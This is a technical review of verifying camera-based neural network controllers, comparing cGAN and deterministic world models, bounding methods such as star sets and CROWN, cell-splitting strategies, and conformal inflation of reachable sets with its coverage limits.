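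The paper is inconsistent about which class is positive. In the text, Geng and colleagues treat an unsafe cell as positive and explain a precision of 1 as meaning that every cell labelled unsafe was unsafe, yet their plots show safe cells labelled unsafe as examples of conservatism. With that definition, a recall of 0.85 on the cart and pole would also mean that the verifier had labelled 15 per cent of the unsafe cells safe. The DWM results make sense if a successful cell is positive. The verifier then proved 85 per cent of the successful cells on the cart and pole and never labelled a failing cell successful. This reading also explains why recall falls when they enlarge the reachable sets to allow for model error, since the verifier should prove fewer cells successful with larger sets.

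The cGAN's mountain car result fits only if unsuccessful cells count as positive, although the other results imply that successful cells do. According to Geng and colleagues, the cGAN's reachable sets grew to cover the entire state space, and the verifier labelled every cell unsuccessful. This gives a recall of 1 if unsuccessful cells are positive. If successful cells were positive, the recall should be 0 and the F1 score should not be 0.80.

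The mountain car row is therefore unreliable, although the described failure is worse for the cGAN than its score indicates. On the other two tasks, verification with the cGAN proved about 9 and 17 percentage points fewer of the successful cells than verification with the DWM. This is a clear loss, but much smaller than the largest tube ratios might suggest.

### Whether the latents are responsible

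These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the latents, because the two models were also trained differently. The cGAN learned from a discriminator, whereas Geng and colleagues trained the DWM to match each true image directly and to lead the controller to the same action as the true image would. Adversarial training might produce a generator whose images change erratically with the state, and such a generator would give wide reachable sets even without a latent.

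A simple test would be to run the cGAN through the same verifier with its latents fixed at zero. If its tubes became about as small as the DWM's, the latents would explain most of the difference. If they stayed large, the cause would be how the generator responds to the state. Geng and colleagues did not try this. Their revised paper includes an experiment intended to show the effect of latents, but it also changes the training loss.

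Some evidence suggests that the training method matters independently of the latents. Akinwande and colleagues fixed the latents at the centre of their range and compared the generated images with held-out frames from the driving simulator. The cGAN from the greyscale braking benchmark had a structural similarity of 0.449 (1 means identical), while a model trained to match the frames directly scored 0.713. The cGAN's training images are unpublished, so part of this gap may come from differences in the training scenes. The comparison was of image quality, not the width of reachable sets, but it shows that fixing the latents doesn't make the two kinds of model equivalent.

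The choice of verifier also affects the comparison, because a loose verifier can add as much width as removing the latents saves. When Geng and colleagues bounded the DWM with plain intervals, its results came close to the cGAN's, and on the pendulum both values were 1.533. An exact match may mean that both had reached a ceiling, so that the number doesn't show how loose either analysis was. The lane-keeping loop behaves similarly. Plain intervals without a latent end at a half-width of 0.38, almost the same as the 0.40 that the latent causes when the analysis keeps the dependence.

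Latents don't always prevent a proof, either, since Akinwande and colleagues resolved the whole greyscale braking benchmark with its four narrow latents in place.

Varying the latents adds possible images, which can't make the exact reachable set smaller. It is still unknown how much of the measured difference the latents explain.

### Spurious width and real variation

The cart and pole, mountain car and pendulum come from Gym, a collection of simulated control tasks in which each state has one camera image. The latents in these comparisons therefore had no real variation to represent, and an ideal cGAN would have learned to produce the same image for a state whatever the latents were. The variation they did cause was spurious, and removing it did not reduce coverage.

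In the runway example, the latents let the model produce both a view of a dash in the centre line and a view of a gap, and a proof should cover both. A deterministic model, which produces one image per state, has to leave out at least one of them. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a more diverse generator covers more of what a real camera might see, and that a deterministic model may match the real camera less closely. Akinwande and colleagues object more strongly that a deterministic model omits the environmental variation that makes vision-based verification hard.

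Both kinds of error can appear in the lane-keeping loop. Suppose the markings on a real road make the reported offset wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction, and this error can change at every step. After 20 steps, the true reachable set has a half-width of about 0.10. The cGAN from the first example, whose latent allows errors of up to 0.4, gives a half-width of 0.40, and a deterministic model that reports the offset perfectly gives 0.0001.

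With a lane limit of 0.05, the deterministic model yields a valid safety proof for the surrogate, but the real vehicle can still leave the lane. With a wider limit of 0.2, the real vehicle would be safe, but the proof would fail because the cGAN's reachable set would extend well past the limit. About three quarters of that set's width would be spurious. Removing only the spurious part would require knowing which latent values correspond to errors that the markings can cause.

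The two latents in the taxiing model's generator also add spurious width to the reachable sets. One number would be enough to describe the real variation if position along the runway were the only missing information, but the verifier allows every combination of the two latents, including pairs that match no position on the runway.

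## 2025 to 2026: learned camera models with no random input

Without latents, a verifier only has to bound physical states. In *Deterministic World Models for Closed-loop Reachability Analysis of End-to-End Vision-based Control* (2025), another version of the DWM paper, Geng, Zhang and colleagues argue that a camera model for verification needs to keep the reachable sets tight and lead the controller to the same actions as the real camera would. In their view, its images don't need to be realistic or varied.

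### A decoder with two inputs

The DWM is a decoder network that turns two state variables, such as the gap and speed in the braking task, into a 96-by-96 greyscale image.

| Layer | Output |
|---|---|
| Fully connected | 32 numbers |
| Fully connected | 64 numbers |
| Fully connected | 432 numbers, arranged as three 12-by-12 grids |
| Transposed convolution | four 24-by-24 grids |
| Transposed convolution | eight 48-by-48 grids |
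| Transposed convolution | one 96-by-96 image |

A transposed convolution spreads each number over a 4-by-4 patch of a larger grid, using fixed weights, and adds the patches where they overlap. This operation is affine, so linear relaxation and star sets handle it exactly. Every layer except the last ends in ReLUs, and the last clips each pixel to the range from black to white.

The decoder has only about 31,000 weights and constants, but it has 21,264 ReLUs, most of them in the 48-by-48 layer. The controller adds another 9,856 ReLUs. A verifier has to follow a set of states through about 31,000 ReLUs and 9,216 clipped pixels to find the range of a single action.

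Each training example is a state and the image the camera takes there. Geng and colleagues sample the states uniformly and place the camera at each one without running the controller, so collecting examples is easy, and it is safe even for states just before a crash. The small imitating networks in *Bridging Dimensions*, by contrast, learned from recorded runs of the image controller.

### Deciding which pixels matter

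The training loss has two terms. If I is the real image at a state, Î the generated one and C the controller, the loss is

L = (1/9,216)·Σ w·(Î − I)² + λ·(C(Î) − C(I))²

The sum runs over all pixels, and w is each pixel's weight. The second term is the squared difference between the controller's actions on the two images, and λ sets its importance.

The weights are there because the background fills most of the picture, so a model can score well on an unweighted average by drawing the background perfectly, even if it puts the car slightly in the wrong place. The first version of the paper based the weights on brightness. That works if the important object is much darker or lighter than a plain background, as in the Gym tasks. But in a driving scene, the brake command may depend on a dull grey bumper and not on a bright patch of sky.

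The revised version measures how much each part of the image affects the controller. It slides a small square patch across the picture, replaces the pixels under the patch with those of a reference image, and records how far the action moves. A pixel's score is the average over all patches that cover it. For each image, the method then rescales the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The result is a saliency map ψ, and the weight of a pixel is

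w = w_low + (w_high − w_low)·ψ

For example, suppose two patches cover a pixel and move the brake command by 0.3 and 0.1. The pixel's score is 0.2. If scores in this image run from 0 to 0.3, ψ is 0.67. With weights from 1 to 10, an error in this pixel counts seven times as much as the same error in a pixel that has no effect.

According to Geng and colleagues, this means training doesn't depend on assumptions about what the important objects look like. (They write that the weights come from the controller's gradients, but the occlusion procedure doesn't compute any.) But if either of two features, such as a car's two tail lights, is enough to make the controller brake, covering one at a time changes little, so both get low weights. The rescaling also gives some pixel in every image the maximum weight, even if no patch in that image has more than a trivial effect on the action.

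The squared pixel error causes a different problem when one state corresponds to several real images, because the prediction with the lowest average squared error is the mean of the possible values. Suppose a runway pixel is white in half of the images taken at some offset and heading, because a dash of the centre line passes through it, and black in the other half. The decoder learns to make it grey, so the generated runway has a faint continuous line where real images show separate dashes. The Gym tasks avoid this problem because they have one image per state.

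### Matching the controller's actions

Geng and colleagues trained the DWM with and without the action term. On the mountain car, adding the term cut the error in the controller's action from 0.248 to 0.018 and the discrepancy between real and modelled trajectories from 3.05 to 0.07 per cent.

An error of 0.248 in the action matters, even though actions range from −1 to 1, because its effect on the car's position can build up over time. At each step, the action u changes the car's velocity by 0.001·u, and the velocity is added to the position. A constant error e therefore moves the car by 0.001·e in the first step, a further 0.002·e in the second, and so on, for a total of 0.21·e after 20 steps (ignoring changes in the slope). On a track 1.8 units long, this displacement is about 0.05 for e = 0.248 and about 0.004 for e = 0.018.

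Another version of the paper gives the maximum trajectory discrepancy for all four tasks. The units differ between tasks, so the figures can be compared only within a column.

| Camera model | Cart and pole | Mountain car | Pendulum | Braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cGAN | 1.472 | 0.054 | 0.358 | 0.012 |
| DWM without the action term | 0.0116 | 0.1019 | 0.0717 | 0.008 |
| DWM with the action term | 0.0047 | 0.0027 | 0.0618 | 0.007 |

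Geng and colleagues conclude that removing the latents is enough to shrink the discrepancy by a factor of 10 to 100. The table supports this only for the cart and pole, where the discrepancy fell by a factor of 127. It fell by a factor of five on the pendulum and by a third on the braking task. It almost doubled on the mountain car, so the model without latents was worse than the cGAN there until training included the action term.

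The action term reduced the remaining discrepancy on every task, by 97 per cent on the mountain car, 60 per cent on the cart and pole, and about 13 per cent on each of the other two.

The loss is an average over the training states, so a low loss doesn't limit the error at any particular state. A vehicle could spend much of its run where the error is largest. Geng and colleagues enlarge the reachable sets to allow for this, as the next section describes.

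### How a large λ ties the model to one controller

Increasing λ makes the actions more accurate, but it can also teach the decoder images that only this controller would accept. A controller with two pixels is enough to show how. Suppose that its action is their average and that the real image has values 0.2 and 0.6, so the correct action is 0.4. Here are two images that a decoder might produce:

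| Generated pixels | Action | Pixel error | Action error squared | Loss, λ = 1 | Loss, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.005 | 0.0025 | 0.0075 | 0.255 |
| 0.7 and 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With λ = 1, the image that looks right has a much lower training loss. With λ = 100, the image with its bright and dark pixels swapped has a slightly lower loss, because the controller's action on that image is exactly correct.

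The swapped pixels do no harm with this controller, but they would if engineers replaced it with one whose action is the second pixel minus the first. The new controller would output 0.4 on the real image and −0.6 on the swapped image, so it would steer the wrong way in the surrogate. On the image that looked right, it would output 0.5.

When λ is very large, the decoder and controller together become much like the imitators in *Bridging Dimensions*. They map a state to the right action, but the intermediate image need not resemble anything the camera sees. The verifier still analyses the real controller's weights, but on inputs the controller would never receive. Even with a small λ, the DWM depends on the controller, because the saliency weights also come from it. A retrained controller that relies on different parts of the scene would need new saliency weights, and probably a new DWM.

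Other learned camera models have no random input and don't involve the controller in training. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) works with Gaussian splats, which represent a scene as many soft, coloured blobs. An optimiser fits the blobs to photographs of the scene, and a fixed formula then renders the view from any camera position and angle. *Abstract Rendering* computes bounds on all the images the camera can produce over a continuous range of positions and angles. It handles scenes with more than 750,000 blobs and is 2 to 14 times faster than the only earlier method of this kind, which works on scenes made of polygons.

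Because the blobs depend only on the scene, engineers could use the same model to verify several controllers. But the model represents only one place, which somebody has to photograph from many angles. It also bounds each pixel separately, so, as described in the first section, its bounds include many images that no camera position could produce.

### From one set of states to the next

The DWM analysis keeps track of how pixels change together by using star sets throughout the vision part of the loop. Each step works as follows:

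1. The verifier writes the current range of states as a star set.
2. It passes the star set through the decoder. The result is an ImageStar, a star set whose centre and directions are images.
3. It passes the ImageStar through the controller, and solves two linear programs to find the smallest and largest possible action.
4. A separate tool called PyBDR takes the range of each state variable and the range of actions, and computes a range for each variable at the next step.
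5. The verifier turns these ranges into a new box-shaped star set and starts again.

In the braking task, suppose that the gap is between 7.00 and 7.02 metres, the speed is between 6.00 and 6.02 m/s, and the vision analysis returns a brake command between 0.50 and 0.53. With the constants from the first section, the lowest possible next speed comes from the lowest speed and the hardest braking:

6.00 − 0.1·(9·0.53 + 0.4) = 5.483

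The highest comes from the highest speed and the gentlest braking:

6.02 − 0.1·(9·0.50 + 0.4) = 5.530

The speed range grows from 0.02 to 0.047 m/s in one step. The next gap is between 6.398 and 6.420 metres, so the gap's range hardly changes.

The star set keeps the relationships between pixels inside the networks, but steps 4 and 5 discard the relationship between the gap and the action. Cai and colleagues reduced this one-step error by composition. Because of the error, the new box includes a car with the smallest gap and the highest speed, the most dangerous combination, even if the controller brakes harder when the obstacle is closer.

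Geng and colleagues also describe a quicker method, which simulates the surrogate from a sample of states in the cell and records the smallest and largest value of each variable at each step. This requires no set computation, but a trajectory that starts between the samples may leave the recorded range, so the range isn't a proven bound, even for the surrogate.

### What each kind of bound costs

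In the single-ReLU example in the first section, interval bounds were too wide, linear relaxation was exact only with the right lower line, and a star set was exact without tuning. In a network with many layers, the tightness of linear relaxation also depends on the direction in which the bounds are calculated.

The simplest form of linear relaxation works forwards through the network, bounding each unit's value above and below by linear functions of the original state. CROWN, a widely used version, works backwards. It starts with the output written in terms of the last hidden layer, then rewrites it in terms of each earlier layer until only the state remains.

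CROWN and the forward method can give different results if several units depend on the same ReLU. Suppose that one unit computes ReLU(x) + x, another computes ReLU(x), and the output is the first minus the second, which equals x. CROWN computes this exactly because the two ReLU terms cancel before it bounds them. The forward method replaces each ReLU term with a pair of lines before the subtraction. It then combines the upper line for the first unit with the lower line for the second, so the gap between the lines widens the output bounds.

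A star set also cancels the terms, because both refer to the same coefficient. If the star set and CROWN start from the same input range for every ReLU, the star set's linear program gives bounds at least as tight as CROWN's for any choice of lower lines.

Tighter methods take more computation:

- Interval bounds store two numbers for each unit and need a single pass through the network.
- Forward linear relaxation stores six numbers for each unit when the state has two variables, because each of the two lines needs two slopes and a constant.
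- CROWN needs the input range of every ReLU before it can choose the lines. Computing these ranges in the same way takes a separate backward pass for each layer, and the largest layer has 18,432 units.
- A star set gains a coefficient and three constraints for every ReLU whose input may be positive or negative. Finding each unit's exact input range takes two linear programs, which for the DWM and its controller could mean about 80,000 per step.

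Star-set tools can reduce the last figure by using quicker estimates for units that clearly stay on one side of zero. Geng and colleagues use the tool StarV for their main results. The extra computation is worthwhile because plain intervals lost most of the advantage of removing the latents, as the previous section described.

The average area of the resulting sets, measured over whole runs, still varied greatly between tasks. All areas in this table are in thousandths:

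| Task | Starting cell | Sampled sets | Star-set analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 0.010 | 0.004 | 1.294 |
| Mountain car | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.069 |
| Pendulum | 0.100 | 0.036 | 0.313 |
| Braking | 0.100 | 0.028 | 0.145 |

Geng and colleagues list the grid spacing, which gives the areas of the starting cells. On average, the computed sets were less than one and a half times as large as the starting cell on the braking task and about 130 times as large on the cart and pole. The sampled sets were smaller than the starting cell on every task, although the true set at step 0 is the whole cell. This suggests that the samples missed much of each cell, so the sizes of the true sets probably lie between the values in the last two columns.

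### Finding the source of the excess width

Geng and colleagues attribute the cart and pole's large reachable sets to its equations of motion, which are the most nonlinear of the four systems. PyBDR has to enclose their curvature at every step. This explanation seems to conflict with the first section's estimate that the vision part causes an average of 67 to 78 per cent of the excess width.

That estimate comes from three widths. Suppose the full analysis gives a range 1.0 wide for the safety margin, an analysis with nearly exact action ranges gives 0.4, and dense sampling suggests that the true range is 0.2 wide. Nearly exact action ranges then remove 0.6 of the total excess of 0.8, so the vision part's share is 75 per cent. The remaining 0.2 comes from the equations of motion.

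The two findings may be compatible, because the vision part's share depends on the size of the box. Each cart-and-pole cell covers one sixtieth of the initial range in each direction, or about 1.7 per cent, and the vision part's share was lower than average in boxes of about that size (see the first section). The equations of motion could therefore be a major source of looseness in very small cells, even if the networks are the main source in larger ones.

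This pattern also suggests using computing time to narrow the range of actions in large cells, which removes most of the excess there. Once the cells are small, splitting them further to help the networks brings less benefit.

### Choosing where to split

Verifiers for controllers that read the state directly had already used splitting to tighten reachable sets. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021) splits the initial set, computes the reachable sets for each piece and takes their union. On a double integrator, a simple model of an object pushed along a line, splitting the set into 16 pieces gave bounds twice as tight as an earlier method's in a tenth of the time. The earlier method used a different relaxation, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of splitting alone. The paper recommends splitting mainly for large sets with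 few variables.

A uniform grid divides easy regions as finely as hard ones. The greedy method in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) first simulates sample runs to estimate the true reachable set. It then repeatedly halves the piece whose computed set extends furthest beyond the samples. It does not split a piece whose computed sets already lie within the sampled sets at every step.

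This rule selects loose sets, which may not be the ones that prevent a verdict. A loose set can still prove safety if it is far from the safety limit, but even slight looseness near that limit can leave a cell unresolved. Tightening alone also cannot settle a mixed cell, which contains both good and bad starting states.

The action-guided method of Geng and colleagues treats those mixed cells separately. It finds them with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that uses measurements at some points to predict values everywhere else and estimate the uncertainty of its predictions. The model predicts the margin by which a run satisfies the property, which is zero at the boundary between good and bad starting states. If the predicted margin runs from −0.2 to 0.3 across a cell, the cell probably straddles the boundary, and the verifier has to keep dividing it until most of its volume lies in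 pieces that are entirely good or entirely bad. Some thin pieces along the boundary will always remain unresolved.

If a cell doesn't appear to straddle the boundary, its states probably all behave alike, and the verdict is probably missing because the tube is too loose. The method then splits the cell along the state variable that most changes the controller's actions. For example, suppose the brake command changes by 0.30 as the gap varies across a cell and by 0.02 as the speed varies. If these effects add, the cell's action range is 0.32. Halving the gap range reduces this to about 0.17, while halving the speed range reduces it only to 0.31. Both splits produce two cells to analyse, so the verifier should split along the gap, which narrows the action range more.

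The Gaussian process and the action comparison only determine where to cut. The star-set analysis still produces the verdict, so a wrong prediction wastes computation but doesn't make the proof unsound.

On the cart and pole, action-guided splitting reduced the unresolved share from 21.88 to 8.18 per cent. It was much less successful on the four-variable braking task, where 55.55 per cent was still unresolved after 800 seconds.

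### Variables that the camera does not show

The braking task is harder to split because two of its variables, the brake strength k and the small constant deceleration a, don't appear in the image. They represent uncertainty in road friction and brake wear. Geng and colleagues let k vary from 8 to 10 and a from 0.3 to 0.55, and hold both constant during each run. The decoder takes only the gap and speed, so two cars that start with the same gap and speed produce the same first image and receive the same first command, even if their brakes differ.

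A common way to choose which state variable to split is to calculate the gradient of the controller's action, or how fast the action changes with each variable. This gradient is exactly zero for k and a, so a method based on it would never split them, however much they affect the outcome.

The earlier braking step shows how large the effect can be. With k = 9 and a = 0.4, the range of the next speed was 0.047 m/s wide. Allowing the full ranges of k and a makes it much wider:

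| Change to the analysis | Width of the next speed range (m/s) |
|---|---|
| None: k from 8 to 10, a from 0.3 to 0.55, u from 0.50 to 0.53 | 0.175 |
| Exact action: u = 0.515 | 0.148 |
| Half the brake range: k from 8 to 9 | 0.122 |

Splitting the brake range in half helps more than a perfect analysis of the camera model and controller would. But gradient-based splitting would keep splitting the gap and speed ranges, which can at best narrow the action range and the small starting range of speeds.

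Brake strength does affect later actions. A car with weaker brakes is going faster after the first step and is closer to the obstacle after the second, so the camera image changes and the controller responds. Comparing actions over several steps can reveal this effect, but the gradient of the current action can't. Speed may pose a similar problem, because a single still frame shows where the obstacle is but not how fast the car is approaching it. An accurate decoder should therefore hardly respond to speed.

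Most of the width caused by k and a is real, unlike the excess width from a loose network bound. At a constant brake command of 0.5, a car at 6 m/s needs about 4.2 metres to stop with the weakest brakes and 3.2 metres with the strongest. The property requires the car to stop between 0 and 3.5 metres from the obstacle, so a difference of a metre can decide whether a run passes. A cell that covers the whole range of k may therefore contain both good and bad runs, even if it covers only a small range of gaps and speeds. No improvement to the camera model or the network bounds would then allow a single verdict for the whole cell.

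However, mixed cells probably do not account for all of the unresolved 55.55 per cent. Geng and colleagues simulated the surrogate from 50,176 starting states spread over the four-variable range, and about 80 per cent satisfied the property. The verifier resolved only 44.45 per cent of the range. Even if it proved the property for all of that portion, this would be little more than half of the states where the property appears to hold.

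## The conformal guarantee for the real camera and what it covers

The verdicts in the previous section hold for images that the decoder generates, but images from the real camera could lead the controller to different actions. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Geng and colleagues used conformal prediction to extend the verdicts to the loop with the real camera. They ranked scores in the same way that *Bridging Dimensions* did for small imitating controllers. The "real" images in these experiments come from the simulator's own renderer, so the results don't involve a physical camera.

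### From a modelled run to a real one

The method samples k initial states from a distribution D₀ and runs the system twice from each, once with real images and once with the DWM's images. The rest follows the trajectory inflation in *Bridging Dimensions*, with the DWM loop replacing the imitator's loop. Each pair's score is the largest difference between the two states at any step, summed over the state variables. Δ is the conformal bound on this score for a failure probability α, and the method enlarges every set in the computed tube by Δ.

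The proof that the inflated tube contains a new real run has three steps:

1. The modelled run from the same initial state stays inside the computed tube. This is certain, because the star-set analysis is sound.
2. The real run stays within Δ of the modelled run at every step. This has a probability of at least 1 − α, by the ranking argument.
3. If step 2 holds, every real state is within Δ of a point in the computed set, so the inflated set contains it. This is also certain.

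Only step 2 of the proof is probabilistic, and the proof does not require the real camera to produce just one image per state. Geng and colleagues list three reasons real and modelled runs differ: the decoder blurs or displaces small details, a physical camera's pixels vary from frame to frame, and small errors compound during a run. The score measures their combined effect, so there is no need to model each one separately.

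This partly resolves the conflict between spurious width and missing variation. In the lane-keeping loop, road markings could make the reported offset wrong by up to 0.1, while the deterministic model had no such error. The model's tube stays within ±0.01, and the real vehicle can depart from the modelled path by at most about 0.10. The inflated tube therefore stays within ±0.11, which fits a lane limit of 0.2, unlike the cGAN's ±0.40.

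With a limit of 0.05, the deterministic model produced a safety proof that did not hold for the real vehicle. Inflation would prevent that proof if Δ exceeded 0.04. But the guarantee is now probabilistic, and it no longer covers every sequence of errors the markings could cause.

### What inflation costs

The table gives the 95 per cent bounds from the experiments. The recall columns show the share of successful cells that the verifier proved for the DWM.

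| Task | Bound, cGAN | Bound, DWM | Recall before inflation | Recall after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 1.472 | 0.093 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Mountain car | 0.054 | 0.022 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Pendulum | 0.358 | 0.049 | 0.93 | 0.65 |

With the cGAN's bounds, no cell can be proved to reach the goal on two of the tasks, however tight the original tube was. The pole must end within 12 degrees (0.209 radians) of upright, so its goal range is 0.42 radians wide. Inflating the tube by 1.472 radians on each side makes it at least 2.94 radians wide, too wide to fit in the goal range. The pendulum's goal range is 0.30 wide, and the inflated tube would be at least 0.72 wide.

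For the DWM, inflating the final set has the same effect as shrinking the goal. The pole's final angle must lie within 0.116 radians of upright, or about 6.7 degrees, instead of 0.209. The pole starts at angles between 0.06 and 0.12, so it must finish slightly more upright than its most tilted starting position. The pendulum's goal shrinks from ±0.150 to ±0.101. The mountain car's target moves only from 0.5 to 0.522 on its 1.8-unit track. Recall also falls most for the pole, then the pendulum, then the mountain car.

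Inflation did not correct any wrong verdicts in these experiments, because every cell proved successful with the DWM was already classified correctly before inflation. Checking this took 360,000 simulated runs for the cart and pole. That many runs would be impractical on a physical machine, and inflation is useful when the verdicts can't be checked this way.

The same cGAN figures appear in the previous section's table of trajectory discrepancies. That table comes from another version of the paper, which reports them as maximum discrepancies instead of 95 per cent bounds and gives different DWM figures for these three tasks. The benefit of including the action term in the training loss is uncertain because the results differ between the two versions. In the version used here, the DWM's bounds without that term were 0.111, 0.029 and 0.054, all lower than the cGAN's, and adding it reduced them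 by only 9 to 24 per cent. In the other version, the DWM's discrepancy on the mountain car was worse than the cGAN's until training included the action term.

### Why the cart and pole lost most

An unstable system amplifies small differences between two runs. Suppose that the real and modelled states start out equal, that image errors add 0.001 to the difference between them at every step, and that the loop multiplies the existing difference by a factor a:

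difference(t+1) = a·difference(t) + 0.001

| a | Difference after 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.005 |
| 1.0 | 0.020 |
| 1.1 | 0.057 |
| 1.2 | 0.187 |

A leaning pole falls faster the further it leans, which raises a above 1. The controller lowers a again only where it reacts correctly and soon enough. On the mountain car, each action changes the velocity only slightly, so a wrong one has little effect over 20 steps. The pendulum is also unstable when upright and had the second-largest bound, which fits this explanation, but three tasks with different units and goals can test it only weakly.

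The score may add to the loss because it sums quantities with different units. If the cart's speed typically differs by 0.08 between the two runs and the pole's angle by 0.01, the score is 0.09. Inflation then widens the range of angles by 0.09, nine times the typical difference in angle.

Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024), avoid this by giving each quantity its own scale. They study systems that have a simulator but no usable equations. They train a network to predict a whole run from its initial state, compute the network's reachable tube with star sets, and inflate the tube. Their score is

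R = max over j of w(j)·R(j)

where R(j) is the error in one state variable at one step and w(j) is its weight. If R is at most R*, every error R(j) is at most R*/w(j) at the same time. With weights of 1/0.08 for the speed and 1/0.01 for the angle, a bound of R* = 1 would widen the speed by 0.08 and the angle by only 0.01. Because the weights can also differ between steps, the early sets don't have to grow as much as the late ones. The weights must come from separate data, not from the calibration runs.

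The training method affects the bound too. The DWM's loss is an average of squared errors, but inflation depends on the 95th percentile of the scores, so a few very bad runs can matter more than a good average. Hashemi and colleagues instead train the network to reduce a chosen percentile. They add a trainable number q and, for the 95th percentile, give each run the loss

0.95·max(R − q, 0) + 0.05·max(q − R, 0)

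The loss weights a score above q 19 times as heavily as a score the same distance below it, so it is lowest when about 95 per cent of scores are below q. A second term makes the error bounds smaller. On a system with two state variables, training with this loss gave a tighter tube than training on squared error. Training a DWM this way would require running the whole control loop during training, because the score depends on complete runs.

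### Inflating only the last set

The theorem covers every step, but in the experiments Geng and colleagues inflated only the final set. This is enough to prove that the system ends in a goal set, which is what the three tasks require, but not that it never enters an unsafe state.

For example, suppose a lane-keeping tube reaches an offset of 0.048 at step 5 and returns to 0.010 by step 20, and Δ is 0.004. The inflated final set reaches 0.014, well within the limit of 0.05. But the inflated set at step 5 would reach 0.052, so a real vehicle could have left the lane and come back. Adding Δ to every set would reveal this without new runs, since the bound already applies at every step.

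A version of the paper that includes the braking task requires the gap to be zero or more at step 10. The gap can only shrink while the car moves forwards, so a positive final gap rules out an earlier collision. But the equations of motion alone allow negative speeds. Full braking would bring a car from 6 m/s to below zero in seven steps, after which the modelled gap would grow again. Checking the final gap therefore rules out an earlier collision only if the analysis also prevents the speed from falling below zero.

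If only the final state matters, the score could be the difference at the last step instead of the largest difference over the run. The bound would never be larger and might be smaller. The gain would be slight for runs that drift steadily apart, because their largest difference comes at the end.

### Comparing the real run with the tube

In *Deterministic World Models for Closed-loop Reachability Analysis of End-to-End Vision-based Control*, Geng and colleagues compare each real run with the computed tube instead of a modelled run. Their score is

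γ = max over t of sd(s(t), R(t))

where s(t) is the real state, R(t) is the reachable set for the cell in which the run started, and sd is the signed distance to the set's boundary, negative inside the set and positive outside it. A run with a score of zero or less never leaves its tube.

This lets slack in the tube absorb some of the model error. Suppose a lane-keeping tube covers ±0.03 throughout a run, and the modelled and real runs differ most when their offsets are 0.010 and 0.025, respectively. The trajectory score is 0.015, which would inflate the tube to ±0.045. If 0.025 is also the real vehicle's largest offset, the tube score is −0.005, so this run requires no inflation. If both scores use the same distance measure, the tube score cannot exceed the trajectory score, because the modelled run lies inside the tube.

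The tube score also suits a cGAN better, because a modelled run with a cGAN depends on its latent values. In the lane-keeping example, those values could take the modelled vehicle to an offset of 0.40 while the real one is at −0.10. The trajectory score would be 0.50, even though the computed set of ±0.40 contains both positions. The cGAN bounds in the table above therefore probably exaggerate how far real runs would leave the cGAN's tubes. With the tube score, the tubes would still be wide, but inflation would not count the effect of the latent values a second time.

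Changing the verifier or partition changes the tubes and therefore the scores. Researchers can rescore the same real runs instead of repeating them, as long as they did not use those runs to choose the new partition.

### One probability for thousands of cells

The 95 per cent guarantee applies to a run whose initial state is drawn from D₀. Statisticians call this marginal coverage, because it is an average over the whole starting range. The theorem doesn't provide conditional coverage, which would hold separately for each cell or each initial state. If the camera and dynamics are deterministic, each initial state either always leads to a run inside the tube or never does.

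The cart and pole's starting range has 3,600 cells. If D₀ is uniform, every run from 180 of them could leave its tube without violating the guarantee, as long as all the other runs stayed inside.

These failures could also be concentrated in the cells the verifier proved. After inflation, it proved 13 per cent of the successful cells, which is at most 13 per cent of all cells. Failures from 5 per cent of all initial states could therefore affect 5/13, or 38 per cent, of the states in proved cells. The theorem's guaranteed probability of success for a run that starts in a proved cell is therefore at most about 62 per cent. The corresponding figures are 92 per cent for the pendulum and 95 per cent for the mountain car, where the verifier proved more cells.

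Nothing this bad appeared in the simulations, where all the proved cells were successful. But the calculation shows why "95 per cent" can't be attached to each green cell on a map of results. Geng and colleagues state as a corollary that a real run reaches the goal with a probability of at least 95 per cent if the inflated final set lies inside the goal. This follows when the tube starts from the whole range of D₀, but not when it starts from one cell and the calibration runs came from the whole range.

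Calibrating each cell separately would solve this, but a finite 95 per cent bound takes at least 19 runs per cell, or 68,400 for the cart and pole. The 360,000 simulations used to label the cells would have been enough. On a physical system, it is more realistic to calibrate a few dozen larger regions, as *Bridging Dimensions* did with 60 runs in each. The guarantee then still averages over initial states, but within a smaller region. The region-by-region error bounds that Geng and colleagues developed for perception networks don't solve the problem either, because their overall probability also averages over initial states.

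### How much depends on the calibration runs

The stated probability is also an average over all the calibration samples that researchers might have collected. They have only one sample, and if it contains unusually few bad runs, the bound will be too small and more than 5 per cent of later runs will exceed it.

Hashemi and colleagues note that the true coverage for a fixed calibration sample follows a Beta distribution with parameters r and k + 1 − r, where r is the rank of the chosen score. With 99 runs and a 95 per cent target, these parameters are 95 and 5. The mean coverage is then 95 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. True coverage is below 95 per cent for about 44 per cent of calibration samples, and below 90 per cent for 2.5 per cent of them.

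Choosing a higher score or collecting more runs reduces this risk. Using the 98th smallest of the 99 scores instead of the 95th lowers the chance of a true coverage below 95 per cent to about 4 per cent, but requires more inflation. With 9,999 runs, the standard deviation of the true coverage falls to about 0.2 percentage points. Geng and colleagues do not state how many runs their bounds are based on, so the spread for their results is unknown.

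A 95 per cent guarantee is also weak for a safety system. If a car brakes 1,000 times under the calibration conditions, about 50 runs could leave the inflated tube. A car outside the tube may still be safe, but the guarantee doesn't limit how far outside the car can go.

Much lower failure probabilities require far more data. For a failure probability of one in a million, a finite bound needs at least 999,999 runs. On the emergency braking benchmark, where a run lasts 11.9 seconds, this would take 138 days of continuous driving, not counting the time to reset the car. With that minimum number of runs, the bound would be the largest score in the sample, so a single bad run could make it useless.

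High confidence is easier to reach in simulation. Hashemi and colleagues computed a 99.99 per cent tube for a quadcopter with 12 state variables over 100 steps, using 20,000 calibration runs. Their earlier method, which bounded each variable at each step separately, would have needed 24 million. But simulated runs directly support a guarantee only for the simulator.

### When the conditions change

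The ranking argument requires the new run to be exchangeable with the calibration runs. A bound measured at noon with a clean lens may fail at dusk or when the lens is dirty. Cars that usually start from difficult states can also exceed the stated failure rate, even if the camera and weather are unchanged.

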